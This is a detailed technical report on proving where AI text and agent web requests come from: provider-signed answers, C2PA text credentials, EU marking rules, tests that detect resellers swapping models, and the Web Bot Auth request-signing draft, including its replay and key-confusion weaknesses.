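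A thief with only the registrar's key could also mark an honest provider as revoked, or bring back a key that the provider had retired.

### Retired and compromised keys

In the first version, retiring a key voided every seal the provider had made with it. Flores recommended retiring only stolen keys, but there was no other way to take a key out of use. A provider that replaced its key every January would have invalidated the evidence for all the previous year's answers.

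In the current version, seals made before a provider retires a key remain valid. If the provider declares the key compromised, every seal made with it becomes invalid, whatever its date, because a thief could put any date on a forgery.

A provider could abuse this second rule. If a sealed answer became the subject of a lawsuit, the provider could declare the key compromised to invalidate the seal. Flores concedes that an outsider can't tell whether the key was really stolen. Flores advises anyone who may need a seal later to save the result of the original check together with the register used for it. A transparency log, an append-only public record, could preserve the register's history for everyone, but Flores leaves that to future work.

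### Valid signatures on misleading answers

If a user types "Repeat this sentence: Acme's pumps are dangerous" and the model complies, the provider signs the reply. The user can then post the signed sentence as the model's opinion of Acme, and the signature is valid under both schemes. Phishers used a similar trick when they typed their message into an app's name and got Google to sign it.

The signed hash of the prompt helps only if the user reveals the prompt, since readers can't recover it from the hash. Readers should distrust a signed answer that comes without its prompt, although the user may have an honest reason to withhold it, such as confidential prices. Even when the user reveals a long prompt, readers can miss the decisive instruction if it is on page 80 of an attached document.

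Even when the prompt is shown, a user can still choose which answer to publish. Models often give different answers to the same question. If a model recommends a certain supplier in 5% of its answers, a user who asks twenty times has a 64% chance of getting that recommendation at least once. The user can then publish it with the full prompt and leave out the other nineteen answers. meawoppl suggests that researchers attach signed outputs to their papers, where such selection would be particularly harmful.

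Under AIRP, every retry must have a new random exchange identifier, so nothing in the seals links the twenty attempts. *The Crovia Seal* (En Nakhai, 2026) proposes a rival receipt in which each issuer's receipts form a hash chain, with each receipt depending on the one before. An auditor with the complete chain could notice missing receipts. But if the issuer is a large model provider, its chain would mix the receipts of all its customers, and a reader who saw one receipt still couldn't tell that the same person had asked nineteen more times. A separate counter for each customer would reveal this, but it would also disclose how much each customer uses the service, and a user could avoid it by opening a second account.

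Hashes also do a poor job of hiding short texts. Suppose Acme has a model decide whether to approve or reject a supplier's bid. Acme shows the supplier the signed record from meawoppl's scheme as proof that the review took place, but withholds the answer. The supplier can hash "approve" and "reject" and see which result matches the hash in the record. If the answer were a whole-number score from 0 to 100, the supplier would need at most 101 attempts.

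The usual remedy is a salt, a random value that the provider hashes together with the text and gives only to the customer. Someone without the salt can't check a guess at the text. Neither meawoppl's record nor AIRP's request digest has a salt. AIRP's random exchange identifier doesn't act as one because it is in a header, outside the part of the request that the provider hashes. AIRP's seal has no hash of the answer, but someone who has the seal of a short streamed answer can still verify the signature against each likely text until one passes.

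### The operator's name is missing

The supplier wants to know whether Acme placed the order, but neither scheme has a field for the customer. A valid seal shows that provider.example served the sentence "Please supply three units of X-42", but not to whom. A fraudster with an account at the same provider could request the same sentence and get a valid seal. In meawoppl's scheme, the provider could use the request number to find the account in its logs, if it had kept them, but the supplier could not.

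The signature might also be invalid by the time the text reaches the supplier. If Acme's agent adds a greeting or an order number, the bytes change and the signature no longer matches. Acme would have to send the original text and its signature separately from the edited message.

The difficulty is greater if the agent orders through the supplier's web interface. The model then writes a tool call, a structured instruction that the agent's software carries out. Flores defines two formats for sealing streamed answers, and both cover only the text addressed to the user. The seal might cover "I'll place that order now" but not the quantity and item number in the tool call. The seal on an answer that arrives all at once covers everything, and a provider may define another streaming format that includes tool calls.

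These signatures are more useful to Acme than to its supplier, which would still need a signature from Acme itself. If the model invented a price, Acme could prove that the provider had served that price and that no router had changed it on the way. Acme could not prove which model had run, since the provider might have signed a false model name.

### Why laboratories do not sign

As far as public documents show, no major provider signs the plain text of its answers. meawoppl wrote in March that no major laboratory offered this, and in August Flores knew of no provider that did. Flores has published software that performs most of the checks, but had to include a mock provider to test it. No registrar is operating. *AFiR SPICE Profile* (2026), an Internet-Draft from June, reports that its signed receipts for model calls are in production use, though not at a major laboratory.

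meawoppl's explanation is economic. A laboratory earns money each time somebody asks its model a question. An unsigned answer is hard to resell because the buyer can't tell whether the model really wrote it. If the answer were signed, a customer who paid three cents for an analysis of a contract could pass it to a hundred others, who could all verify it without paying the laboratory. The signature would make each answer more valuable while reducing the number of answers sold.

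The post offers no evidence from inside a laboratory, and its argument seems exaggerated. People can already copy an answer and pass it on for free. Signing therefore loses the laboratory a sale only when someone would otherwise have paid for a new answer because they distrusted the copy. Many business questions also concern private matters, such as Acme's stock of X-42, and the answers have little resale value. A laboratory could also charge extra for signatures. meawoppl expects laboratories to compromise by signing only for some customers or models, or by letting signatures expire.

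Legal risk may be a stronger motive for not signing. A signed answer containing dangerous medical advice is evidence that the laboratory can't disown. meawoppl counts this as a benefit of signing, and it is one for an injured patient, but the laboratory's lawyers may see it as a liability. Customers may also have reservations, because a stolen chat log with valid signatures would be as easy to authenticate as the leaked Podesta emails.

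The work is also harder than the "afternoon of engineering" that meawoppl estimates. Flores had to handle streaming, altered requests and key replacement, and corrected the design within four days of publishing it. A provider that also sells its models through cloud companies would have to decide who holds the signing keys there. Patents are less of an obstacle, at least for AIRP. Flores has applied for a patent on related client software but told the IETF that it would not cover the seal or the register.

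Demand for signatures is also low so far, because almost nobody has software that would check them. Flores tries to address this by having verifiers report an unsealed answer without treating it as an error, so customers can install the software before any provider signs.

### Content Credentials in plain text

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, has a standard for signing AI-generated images and other files. Its Content Credentials are signed statements about a file's origin. They are normally stored inside the file in a block of data called a manifest, but plain text has no place for such a block.

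C2PA hides the manifest in the text using variation selectors, invisible characters that normally choose between different forms of the character before them (Constable and Hadley, *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, 2026). Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has 256 variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so software can write any manifest as a string of them. A 5,000-byte manifest would add about 5,000 invisible characters to Acme's 34-character sentence.

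The hidden characters persist when someone copies and pastes the text, according to the *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*. This is an advantage over AIRP's seal, which arrives separately from the text, so Acme would have to save and forward it. But anyone can strip the characters out. Constable and Hadley, writing for the committee that maintains Unicode, find that the scheme breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. C2PA's implementation guidance also offers the option of keeping the manifest in a separate repository when a format can't hold it.

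### What the EU requires for text

Constable and Hadley suspect that the European Union's AI Act may have created some of the urgency behind C2PA's scheme. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their outputs in a machine-readable form, so that others can detect them as artificial. This requirement has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes that older systems had until 2 December to comply and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

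A voluntary code of practice describes how providers can comply. By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed its section on marking, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral (European Commission, 2026).

The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) requires signed metadata and an invisible watermark for most kinds of content. For free-form text, which can't carry metadata, it accepts a watermark alone. A text watermark is a statistical pattern, which a provider can create by making the model slightly favour certain words. The code requires one for texts of more than 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, so Acme's order is too short to need one. According to the code, a watermark may be less reliable at around that length than in very long texts.

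Text inside a PDF, a Word document or a web page does need signed metadata. The code doesn't name a technology for signing it, but the IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, concludes that only C2PA meets the code's requirements. The metadata only has to state whether the content is AI-generated or manipulated. The code encourages providers to add the company's name and the time, and the model's name is optional.

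The code's detection rules are its closest equivalent to meawoppl's receipts. Signatories must offer a service that checks whether their system produced a given text. On request, the service must return a signed result with a hash of the text and the time of the check. The result would show only whether the provider's system generated the text, not for whom. Providers may also restrict watermark detection for free-form text to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, so Acme's supplier might not have access.

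Business orders may be exempt from the marking duty. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, lists short outputs, source code and translations among the exemptions in the Commission's guidelines. William Fry identifies a narrow exception for some business-to-business uses.

Article 50(1) is closer to the supplier's question. In guidelines adopted on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets it as requiring providers to design AI agents that tell the people they deal with that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. If a clerk at the supplier reads the order, Acme's agent should name Acme. If only the supplier's software processes it, the rule doesn't apply, because the guidelines exclude exchanges between machines when the output isn't meant to reach a person.

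The guidelines recommend that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way where feasible, and suggest using credentials stored in the EU's digital identity wallets, but they don't require a signature. An agent could comply by writing "I am an AI agent acting for Acme" at the top of its email, and a fraudster's agent could write the same.

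## Whether the named model produced the signed text

Suppose Acme buys model access from a reseller that charges for example-model-4 but answers with a small free model. The reseller signs each answer with its own key and writes "example-model-4" in the model field. The signature verifies even though the model name is false, because the signature covers the name but not the computation that produced the text.

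A seal from the laboratory, such as AIRP's, would expose this reseller, which doesn't have the laboratory's key. It wouldn't help if the laboratory itself were cutting costs.

Signing still helps Acme, because the reseller can't later deny making its claim about the model. Acme can keep the signed answer until evidence emerges from an audit, a lawsuit or a former employee. But Acme has to show that the claim is false, which is hard to do from the text alone.

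### Audits of resellers

Some resellers appear to swap models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied "shadow APIs", unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5, often in countries the AI laboratories don't serve. They found 17 such services in use in 187 research papers. In late 2025 they tested eight models at each of three services, or 24 endpoints. Their main test, LLMmap, sends a set of questions and compares the answers with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints matched a model other than the one sold. At two services, the model sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and one of those services charged the official GPT-5 price.

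On endpoints that Zhang and colleagues set up, the test wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. At a 3% false-alarm rate, false alarms would account for less than one of the eleven failures. However, four of the eleven matched a larger or newer model than the one sold, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, which would hardly save the reseller money. Careless routing or confusion between related models may explain some of these four, so the 46% failure rate probably overstates deliberate downgrading.

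An endpoint can also pass an identity test and still give poor service. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its name at all three services but answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% through Google. The researchers suspect that the services ran the real model with its reasoning reduced or switched off. If so, a signed model name would have been true, but customers would still have received much less than they paid for.

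Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, tested ten commercial gateways, which sell many companies' models through one account. They trained a classifier on answers from the official services and then collected 275 answers per model from each gateway. The classifier recognised 97% of the official GPT-5 answers. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, it recognised between 13% and 97% of the answers, and at three of them it recognised fewer than half.

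Both studies used the AI labs' own services as the reference, so they can show that a reseller's GPT-5 differs from OpenAI's, but not whether OpenAI serves the model it names.

### Quantised models and partial substitution

A provider can cheat less visibly by quantising the model, which means storing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) with fewer bits. This reduces the cost and often changes the answers very little. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four models from their 8-bit versions. The classifiers were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

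A dishonest provider can also swap only some of the answers. Cai and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares a provider's answers with a reference set. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit copy of the model, the test flagged the provider about as rarely as it would an honest one.

Newer tests do better. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) measures how unlikely the claimed model would be to give each answer. An honest provider's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test corrects for that shift before counting the answers that still stand out. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in API charges, the median detection rate across 16 test settings was 99% when a provider swapped 10% of its answers. The false alarm rate was at most 7% at each of 26 honest endpoints.

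The test caught a much smaller share of cheating providers when the substitute was the model's own predecessor. In one case, it caught 19% with 100 requests, 33% with 200 and 62% with 400. In another, where the predecessor ran on its developer's platform and gave long answers, the test almost never caught the 10% swap, even with 400 requests. Endpoints using 4-bit weights also passed when the answers were short.

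API-TAIL needs the claimed model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as GPT or Claude. The test in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) doesn't need the weights. It asks for random digits or strings, because each model's answers follow a distinctive pattern. The paper simulated cheating gateways using answers from 17 commercial models. With 80 queries, the test caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time on average, excluding 54 of the 272 model pairs that were too hard to distinguish. It also found differences in 14 of 15 comparisons between providers serving the same open model, because of quantisation and other technical choices. A very sensitive test can therefore flag a provider that is running the right model.

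A dishonest provider can also adapt by sending recognisable test questions to the genuine model, or by training a cheap model to imitate the expensive one's fingerprint.

All these tests need many answers from a service, so none can establish which model wrote a single 34-character order. Signatures would help an auditor test Acme's archive of signed answers, since the reseller couldn't dismiss the answers as invented. But Acme would have to hand over the whole archive, because an honest reseller could fail a test run on only the oddest answers.

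### Hardware attestation

A customer could also ask for evidence about the computer that produced the answer. Some chips, including Nvidia's H100, can run software in an enclave, a protected area designed to keep out even the machine's owner. The chip can then attest to what is running there:

1. The provider loads its serving software into the enclave, together with a hash of the model's weights.
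2. The hardware hashes what has been loaded. The result is called the measurement.
3. The software creates a key pair inside the enclave and gives the public key to the hardware.
4. The hardware signs the measurement and the public key together, with a key that the manufacturer built in. This signed report is called a quote.
5. The customer's software checks the quote and compares the measurement with the published value for the expected software and weights.
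6. It then accepts answers signed with the enclave's key.

The software also has to check that the weights match the hash. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) describes how the company Tinfoil does this. Tinfoil publishes one hash covering all the weight files, and the operating system checks each block against it when the block is read. A changed block causes a read error.

Running the model in an enclave slows it slightly. Cai and colleagues ran a model with 8 billion parameters on one H100 with and without the enclave. With 64 simultaneous requests, the enclave reduced throughput by about 3% and delayed the first word by 11 milliseconds. With a single request, it reduced throughput by 15%.

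The customer still has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the firmware. dcolley notes that current GPU enclaves lack protection against physical attacks, which is a serious gap when the suspect owns the building that houses the chip. The customer also needs to know which hash belongs to which model. Anyone can download an open model and hash it, but for a closed model the customer has to rely on the laboratory to supply the correct hash. Attestation would still show whether the laboratory was using the same weights as last month.

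*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a simpler version for resellers, who would run only a small relay program in an enclave. The customer's software would check the relay's measurement before sending a request, to confirm that the relay passes the bytes on unchanged. This would stop a reseller from swapping models even if the laboratory signed nothing, but it would not verify which model the laboratory runs.

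### Recomputing sampled answers

An auditor with a copy of the model could run the prompt again and compare the answers, but the same model often gives different answers, even with the randomness turned off. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers affects the last digits, and that order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different answers. According to *LLM-42* (2026), the popular serving programs vLLM and SGLang now offer a mode that removes this variation, but an exact match still requires the provider and the auditor to use the same hardware and software.

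Karvonen and colleagues designed a check that tolerates small differences:

1. The provider and the auditor agree on the model, its settings and a seed, the number that determines the random choices.
2. The provider generates an answer one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one).
3. The auditor feeds the prompt and the finished answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass.
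4. At each position, the auditor uses the seed to work out which token its own copy would have chosen, and measures how far the provider's token fell short of it.
5. The auditor averages these gaps and compares the result with the gaps found on honest machines.

More than 98% of tokens match exactly. The check detected 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens but needed between 1,000 and 5,000 to detect subtler changes. It missed some of the smallest changes when the auditor's hardware differed from the provider's.

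The provider pays nothing extra, and the auditor needs to recompute only a sample. If a provider swaps 10% of its answers, a random sample of 50 has a 99.5% chance of including a swapped one, though that answer must be long enough to test. The auditor must choose the sample at random, and the provider must not be able to change its answers afterwards. Signatures help because they fix each answer before the auditor chooses.

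The 12 tokens of Acme's order are too few for this check. A variant in which the provider also sends a compressed record of the model's internal values might work, since it detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens. A provider could compute such a record for text the model never wrote, but only by running the real model, which removes the saving.

Either way, the auditor needs the weights. For a closed model, the laboratory would have to admit an auditor whom the customer trusts.

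### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would let the laboratory keep its weights secret. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. For each request, it runs the model and computes a proof, which the customer's software checks against the prompt, the answer and the commitment. According to *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026), a valid proof shows that some set of weights matches the commitment and produces this answer in the declared type of model. The customer still has to trust that the commitment belongs to the advertised model.

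The main obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2024 system that needs 803 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion parameters. At that speed, a proof for Acme's order would take more than two and a half hours, and one for a 2,000-token report would take 18 days. dcolley lists a 2025 system that needs about 150 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion parameters, or half an hour for the order.

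Proving only part of the computation takes less time. In *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), the provider commits to every stage before the verifier chooses which ones the provider must prove. With a small model, proving seven of 47 stages took 22% of the time needed to prove them all. A provider that falsified a single stage would often go undetected, but one that ran a different model throughout would have false values at nearly every stage.

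Proof systems also work with simpler arithmetic than ordinary AI chips use. Lim and Yong prove a converted version of the model, whose top choice of token matches the original's about 85% of the time. The proof applies to a provider's answers only if the provider serves this converted version. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to remove this restriction by proving the computation that a commercial service runs, within published error limits.

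### The Sharif draft

Sharif (2026), in *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, combines several of these pieces in a chain of signed records. This individual Internet-Draft is dated 31 March 2026 and expired on 2 October. The records contain, among other things:

```
1. training data    a hash covering every document
2. model weights    hash of the weights; hash of record 1
3. quantised copy   hash of the new weights; hash of record 2 (optional)
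4. deployment       hash of the weights in use; hash of record 2 or 3;
                    public key for outputs; hardware quote
5. output           hashes of the prompt, the answer and the weights;
                    name of the deployment
```

An auditor starts from the output and works backwards, checking each signature and comparing the hashes.

The deployment record is the weakest part of the chain for detecting substitution. The provider states in this record that a machine is running weights with a certain hash and signing outputs with a certain key. A provider that loads a cheap model can enter the expensive model's hash, and all the signatures in the chain will still verify and all the hashes will still match.

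Only the hardware quote could expose the lie, because the chip signs it. But Sharif's steps for checking the full chain don't include checking the quote. The draft also doesn't require the quote to cover the weights or the output key, so a provider could insert a genuine quote from a machine running something else. To prevent this, the draft would have to require the quote to cover both and require the auditor to check them. The steps also omit the quantisation record, although quantised copies are among the hardest substitutes to detect from text.

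The draft's rules for old keys also weaken the customer's evidence. Under these rules, providers should replace output keys at least monthly and remove each old key from the public key file after a recommended 30 days. Providers keep a copy in their own archive, but a customer who discovers a substitution a year later would have to ask the accused provider for the key. Acme should therefore save the deployment record with its signed answers, because that record contains the output key and the provider's signature.

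## Web Bot Auth: signing an agent's web requests

Acme's agent could place its order through the supplier's website instead of by email. It would open the page for item X-42, read the price and submit an order form. Opening the page and submitting the form each send an HTTP request, a message that asks for a page or delivers form data. DKIM doesn't cover these requests, and a model provider's seal would cover only the model's text, not the request that Acme's software builds from it. Web Bot Auth, which an IETF working group is developing, lets the agent sign each request.

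### User-agent strings and IP addresses

Most requests include a user-agent string, a line of text in which the sending program names itself. Any program can send any text there. *AI agent traffic surges as security systems struggle to detect impostors* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that malicious bots use this to pose as trusted AI tools. Honest agents can also have trouble naming themselves in the string, because an agent that controls a Chrome browser may have to present itself as Chrome for pages to display properly.

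Websites can also compare the sender's IP address with a list that the agent's company publishes. An address is harder to fake than a name, but most agents run on rented cloud machines, and the cloud company may share their addresses among customers or reassign them. Muse, the personal agent that Meta made fully available in September 2026, runs on a virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that DataDome, a bot-detection company, found that 99.3% of a sample of Muse's requests came from cloud and content-delivery networks. A company can buy its own block of addresses, but blocks are expensive and may have a bad reputation from a previous owner.

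hrbrmstr (2026), in *A Scanner Named ARWP*, describes an attempt to trace a visitor with these two clues. In August, a program calling itself "arwp-scanner/0.1" sent 56 requests to the blogger's website. The name led to an open-source project on GitHub. The eight IP addresses belonged to Microsoft and matched a list that GitHub publishes for machines on which its customers run automated jobs. But anyone can download the project's scanner and run it on those machines, so neither clue identified the person who had.

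Cloudflare, whose servers filter traffic for many websites, proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. It rejected the alternative of having an agent agree on a password with each website, because developers would have to maintain a separate secret for every site their bot visits.

### One signed request

Web Bot Auth builds on HTTP Message Signatures, which the IETF published as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Proxies and other software often change parts of a request on its way to a website, so a signature over the whole request would often fail. *Signing HTTP Messages* (Backman, Richer and Sporny, 2020), an early draft of the standard, therefore lets the sender sign selected parts.

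RFC 9421 does not specify which parts of a request a bot should sign or where a website can find the bot's key. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) specifies both. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. The working group adopted their draft on 1 September 2026, and the current version expires on 5 March 2027.

Suppose Acme's agent asks for the page about X-42. A minimal signed request would look like this, with the long values shortened:

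```
GET /items/X-42 HTTP/1.1
Host: supplier.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://purchasing.acmecorp.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796030100; expires=1796116500;
  keyid="poqkLG..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNFx5...:
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request. The Signature-Agent header gives the web address where Acme publishes its keys, and the label "sig1" links the three signature headers.

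The brackets in Signature-Input list the covered components, the parts of the request that the agent signs. "@authority" stands for the name of the website, here supplier.example. The agent must also sign its own Signature-Agent entry, so nobody can replace Acme's address without breaking the signature. The created and expires values count seconds since the start of 1970. Here they correspond to 9:15 a.m. on 30 November 2026 and the same time the next day, so the signature lasts 24 hours, the longest lifetime that Meunier and Major recommend. The keyid is a hash of the public key, and the tag keeps the signature from being mistaken for one with another purpose.

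The agent puts these values into a fixed layout and signs the result:

```
"@authority": supplier.example
"signature-agent";key="sig1": "https://purchasing.acmecorp.example"
"@signature-params": ("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
  created=1796030100; expires=1796116500;
  keyid="poqkLG..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
```

It doesn't send this text, because the supplier's software can rebuild it from the request. The software then works as follows:

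1. It reads the three headers and checks the tag and the expiry time.
2. It looks for a stored key that has this keyid and came from Acme's address.
3. If it has none, it fetches Acme's key directory and picks out the key with this keyid.
4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request as it arrived and verifies the signature against the key.

Meunier and Major recommend distinguishing three results. A request is "verified" if everything matches, "invalid" if a check fails, and "unverified" if the software can't determine either, for instance because Acme's web server is down. A website should treat an unverified request much as it would have before the protocol existed.

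Many websites will leave these steps to a company such as Cloudflare, whose servers receive the requests first.

### The key directory and the role of DNS

The key directory is a file at a fixed path on Acme's web server, /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory. The server might return this:

```
Cache-Control: max-age=86400

{"keys": [{"kty": "OKP", "crv": "Ed25519", "kid": "poqkLG...",
           "x": "JrQLj5...", "use": "sig"}]}
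```

The "x" field contains the public key, and the first line lets the supplier's software keep the file for 86,400 seconds (one day).

Web Bot Auth relies on DNS less than DKIM does. The supplier's software uses DNS to find the web server for purchasing.acmecorp.example, then fetches the key from that server over HTTPS. Under Groundmark, the key would be in a DNS TXT record. The server's TLS certificate authenticates the domain, so an attacker can't substitute a false key just by forging a DNS answer. The draft doesn't require DNSSEC.

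By convention, only a domain's operator controls paths that begin with /.well-known/. The draft lets the Signature-Agent header point to a key file elsewhere on a server, but TLS confirms only the server's name. On a site that gives each customer a page, a key file outside /.well-known/ might belong to a customer rather than the domain's operator.

Fetching the directory is risky for the supplier because a stranger chooses the address its software contacts. An attacker could give the address of a machine inside the supplier's network, or of a server that sends an endless file. Meunier and Major advise verifiers to block private network addresses and to limit the size and duration of the download. Verifiers must not follow redirects automatically.

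### What the signature identifies

A successful check gives the supplier the URL that its software fetched and a key published there. The URL is the identifier, so the supplier can log, rate-limit or block it as it would an IP address. Acme can replace its key without losing its standing with the supplier, because the URL stays the same.

The software takes this URL from the request because a website can't know in advance who will visit. Flores's objection to letting a message name its own authority therefore applies, and a fraudster with a look-alike domain will pass every check. To recognise Acme, the supplier must already know the right URL from a contract or earlier orders. Meunier and Major's main aim is more modest, to let a website tell that it is dealing with the same party as before.

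A valid Web Bot Auth signature doesn't show who operates the agent, who its human user is, whether the agent is harmless or whether it has permission to make the request. A blocked agent can also abandon its URL and set up another. The protocol isn't designed to prevent this, because it is meant for honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

The URL may also belong to someone other than the operator. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", a category the company created in 2025 for agents that are directed by users but whose requests are signed by the hosting platform. If Acme rented its purchasing agent from such a platform, the supplier would learn the platform's name and would have to ask the platform which customer had sent the order. Amazon's agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, signs its browser traffic with a key for the whole service, although Amazon plans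 to offer keys for individual customers. In November 2026 Cloudflare announced a partial remedy, a "Hashed User ID" that lets a website act against one user of a shared agent without blocking the rest, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*.

A request can also have two signatures. If Acme's agent works through a browser that another company runs in the cloud, the agent can sign with Acme's key and the browser company with its own. The browser company's signature can cover Acme's signature and everything Acme signed. The supplier then has evidence that the browser company forwarded a request signed with Acme's key. This doesn't prove that Acme authorised the browser company to act for it, let alone to buy anything. That would take separate proof of permission.

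### Using Acme's signature to place an order

The minimal signature above covers the name of the website but not the page, the type of request or any form data. Suppose an intruder can read the supplier's server logs, which happen to include the full headers. At six in the evening the intruder copies the three signature headers from the morning's request into a new one:

```
POST /orders HTTP/1.1
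Host: supplier.example
(the same three signature headers)

item=X-42&quantity=3000
```

The supplier's software rebuilds the signed text. The website's name and Acme's URL are the same as in the morning, and the signature is valid for more than 15 more hours, so the check succeeds and the software attributes an order for three thousand units to Acme. The intruder can keep sending requests of any kind to this website until 9:15 the next morning, but not to other websites, because the signed text includes the name supplier.example.

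The damage depends on how the supplier uses the signature. If the supplier also requires a login before accepting orders, the intruder can't buy anything, but they could still download the whole catalogue thousands of times in Acme's name until the supplier blocks Acme.

TLS encrypts requests in transit, so the intruder must find them somewhere readable, such as a log file, a proxy or a debugging tool. In an exchange that Meunier (2025) later forwarded to another IETF mailing list, Dennis Jackson suggested that impersonation was not a concern, because with TLS only parties the website trusts would see the signature. Meunier agreed that TLS reduced the risk and left each website to decide whether to accept repeated signatures. Jackson's argument is reasonable for a website that runs its own servers and keeps few records, but less convincing when several companies' systems handle each request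 and any of them may log it.

Acme can prevent the attack by also signing the request type and the path. A signature for reading /items/X-42 then fails on an order sent to /orders. To protect the order itself, the agent would have to add a Content-Digest header, which contains a hash of the form data, and sign that too. Otherwise someone who obtained the signed order could change "3" to "3000" and send it again.

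Meunier and Major recommend that the signature cover the type and path but don't require it, and they make the digest optional. They reason that most automated requests only fetch pages and have no form data, and that a compulsory digest would force agents to hold large uploads in memory before sending them. These defaults make sense for a crawler, a program that collects pages in bulk, but are poor for an agent that spends money. A supplier can refuse a request and list the parts it wants signed, and the agent can then try again with a signature that covers them.

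A shorter lifetime also helps. Cloudflare suggests about one minute, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), which would have made the morning's signature useless by evening. But software watching the logs could copy a signature within that minute, and very short lifetimes cause failures when the two computers' clocks disagree. A stricter remedy is a nonce, a random value that the agent includes in each signature and the website accepts only once. The website must remember every nonce until the signature expires, and all its servers must share the list. Cloudflare recommends such a short lifetime because it doesn't check for repeated nonces.

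Most of the sample signatures that Meunier and Major provide for testing cover only the minimum and remain valid for 100 years. The draft warns developers not to copy this, but some probably will.

A minimal signature is also weak evidence. If Acme denied the order three months later, the supplier could show only that Acme's key had signed some request to its website on 30 November. To prove the order and its quantity, the supplier would need a signature that covered the path and the digest.

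### Crediting an attacker's key to Acme

A careless verifier can also attribute a request to Acme when Acme has signed nothing at all. To save time, the supplier's software stores the keys it has fetched. Suppose it files them by keyid alone, without noting which URL each key came from. An attacker who owns mallory.example can exploit this:

1. The attacker creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at mallory.example.
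2. The attacker sends a properly signed request that names mallory.example. The supplier's software fetches the directory and stores the key under its keyid.
3. The attacker sends another request, signed with the same key, but writes Acme's URL in the Signature-Agent header.
4. The software finds the keyid in its store and doesn't fetch anything. The signature verifies, and the software attributes the request to Acme.

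The requirement to sign the Signature-Agent header doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker is the signer and can sign a false URL. The supplier's software never contacts Acme's server, so Acme can't detect the attack or stop it by publishing or removing keys.

The keyid identifies a key but not its owner. It is easy to mistake it for a safe label for the store because it is a hash of the key, and no two keys share one. Meunier and Major require verifiers to look keys up by URL and key together. Software that followed this rule would find no entry for this key under Acme's URL in step 4. It would fetch Acme's directory, fail to find the key there, and decline to attribute the request to Acme.

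At an IETF meeting in Montréal in November 2025, Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own URL, according to the minutes (IETF, 2025). The owner of mallory.example could copy Acme's public key into their own directory and claim to have sent Acme's requests. The signature on each request guards against this because it covers Acme's URL. The draft also recommends that a server sign its directory with every key listed in it, which someone without the private keys can't do. The directory signature is optional when a verifier fetches the directory itself.

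### Removing a stolen key

If a thief copies Acme's private key, Acme can only respond by removing the public key from its directory. Cached copies of the directory, like cached DNS records, stay in use until they expire. With the one-day limit in the example, a website that fetched the directory just before Acme removed the key can keep accepting the thief's signatures for almost 24 hours.

Meunier and Major state that removing a key does not revoke it, and their draft provides no way to revoke one. Acme can telephone the supplier, but Acme may not know every website that has stored its key. It could have set a one-hour limit before the theft, which would have made websites fetch the key more often, but changing the limit afterward doesn't affect copies that websites already have.

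Meunier and Major describe short signature lifetimes as the only measure that works faster. That seems true only of captured signatures, because a thief who has the private key can keep signing new requests however quickly each signature expires.

Acme must also keep its web server running during the emergency. If a fetch fails, verifiers have to keep the keys they have stored, because otherwise every brief outage would disable honest agents. They have evidence that Acme has withdrawn the stolen key only when they successfully fetch its key directory and the key is not listed.

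The draft also doesn't provide for an archive of old directories, so a supplier that wants to keep a signed request as evidence has to save the key and record where it found it.

### Which companies sign and which check

Several large AI companies have begun to sign their agents' web requests, though most sign only some of them. Rijo reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs its outgoing requests. Google signs a subset of its agent's requests, under the name agent.bot.goog, and calls this experimental. It advises websites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat signatures as a supplement. Browserbase, which runs cloud browsers for other companies' agents, supports the protocol in partnership with Cloudflare.

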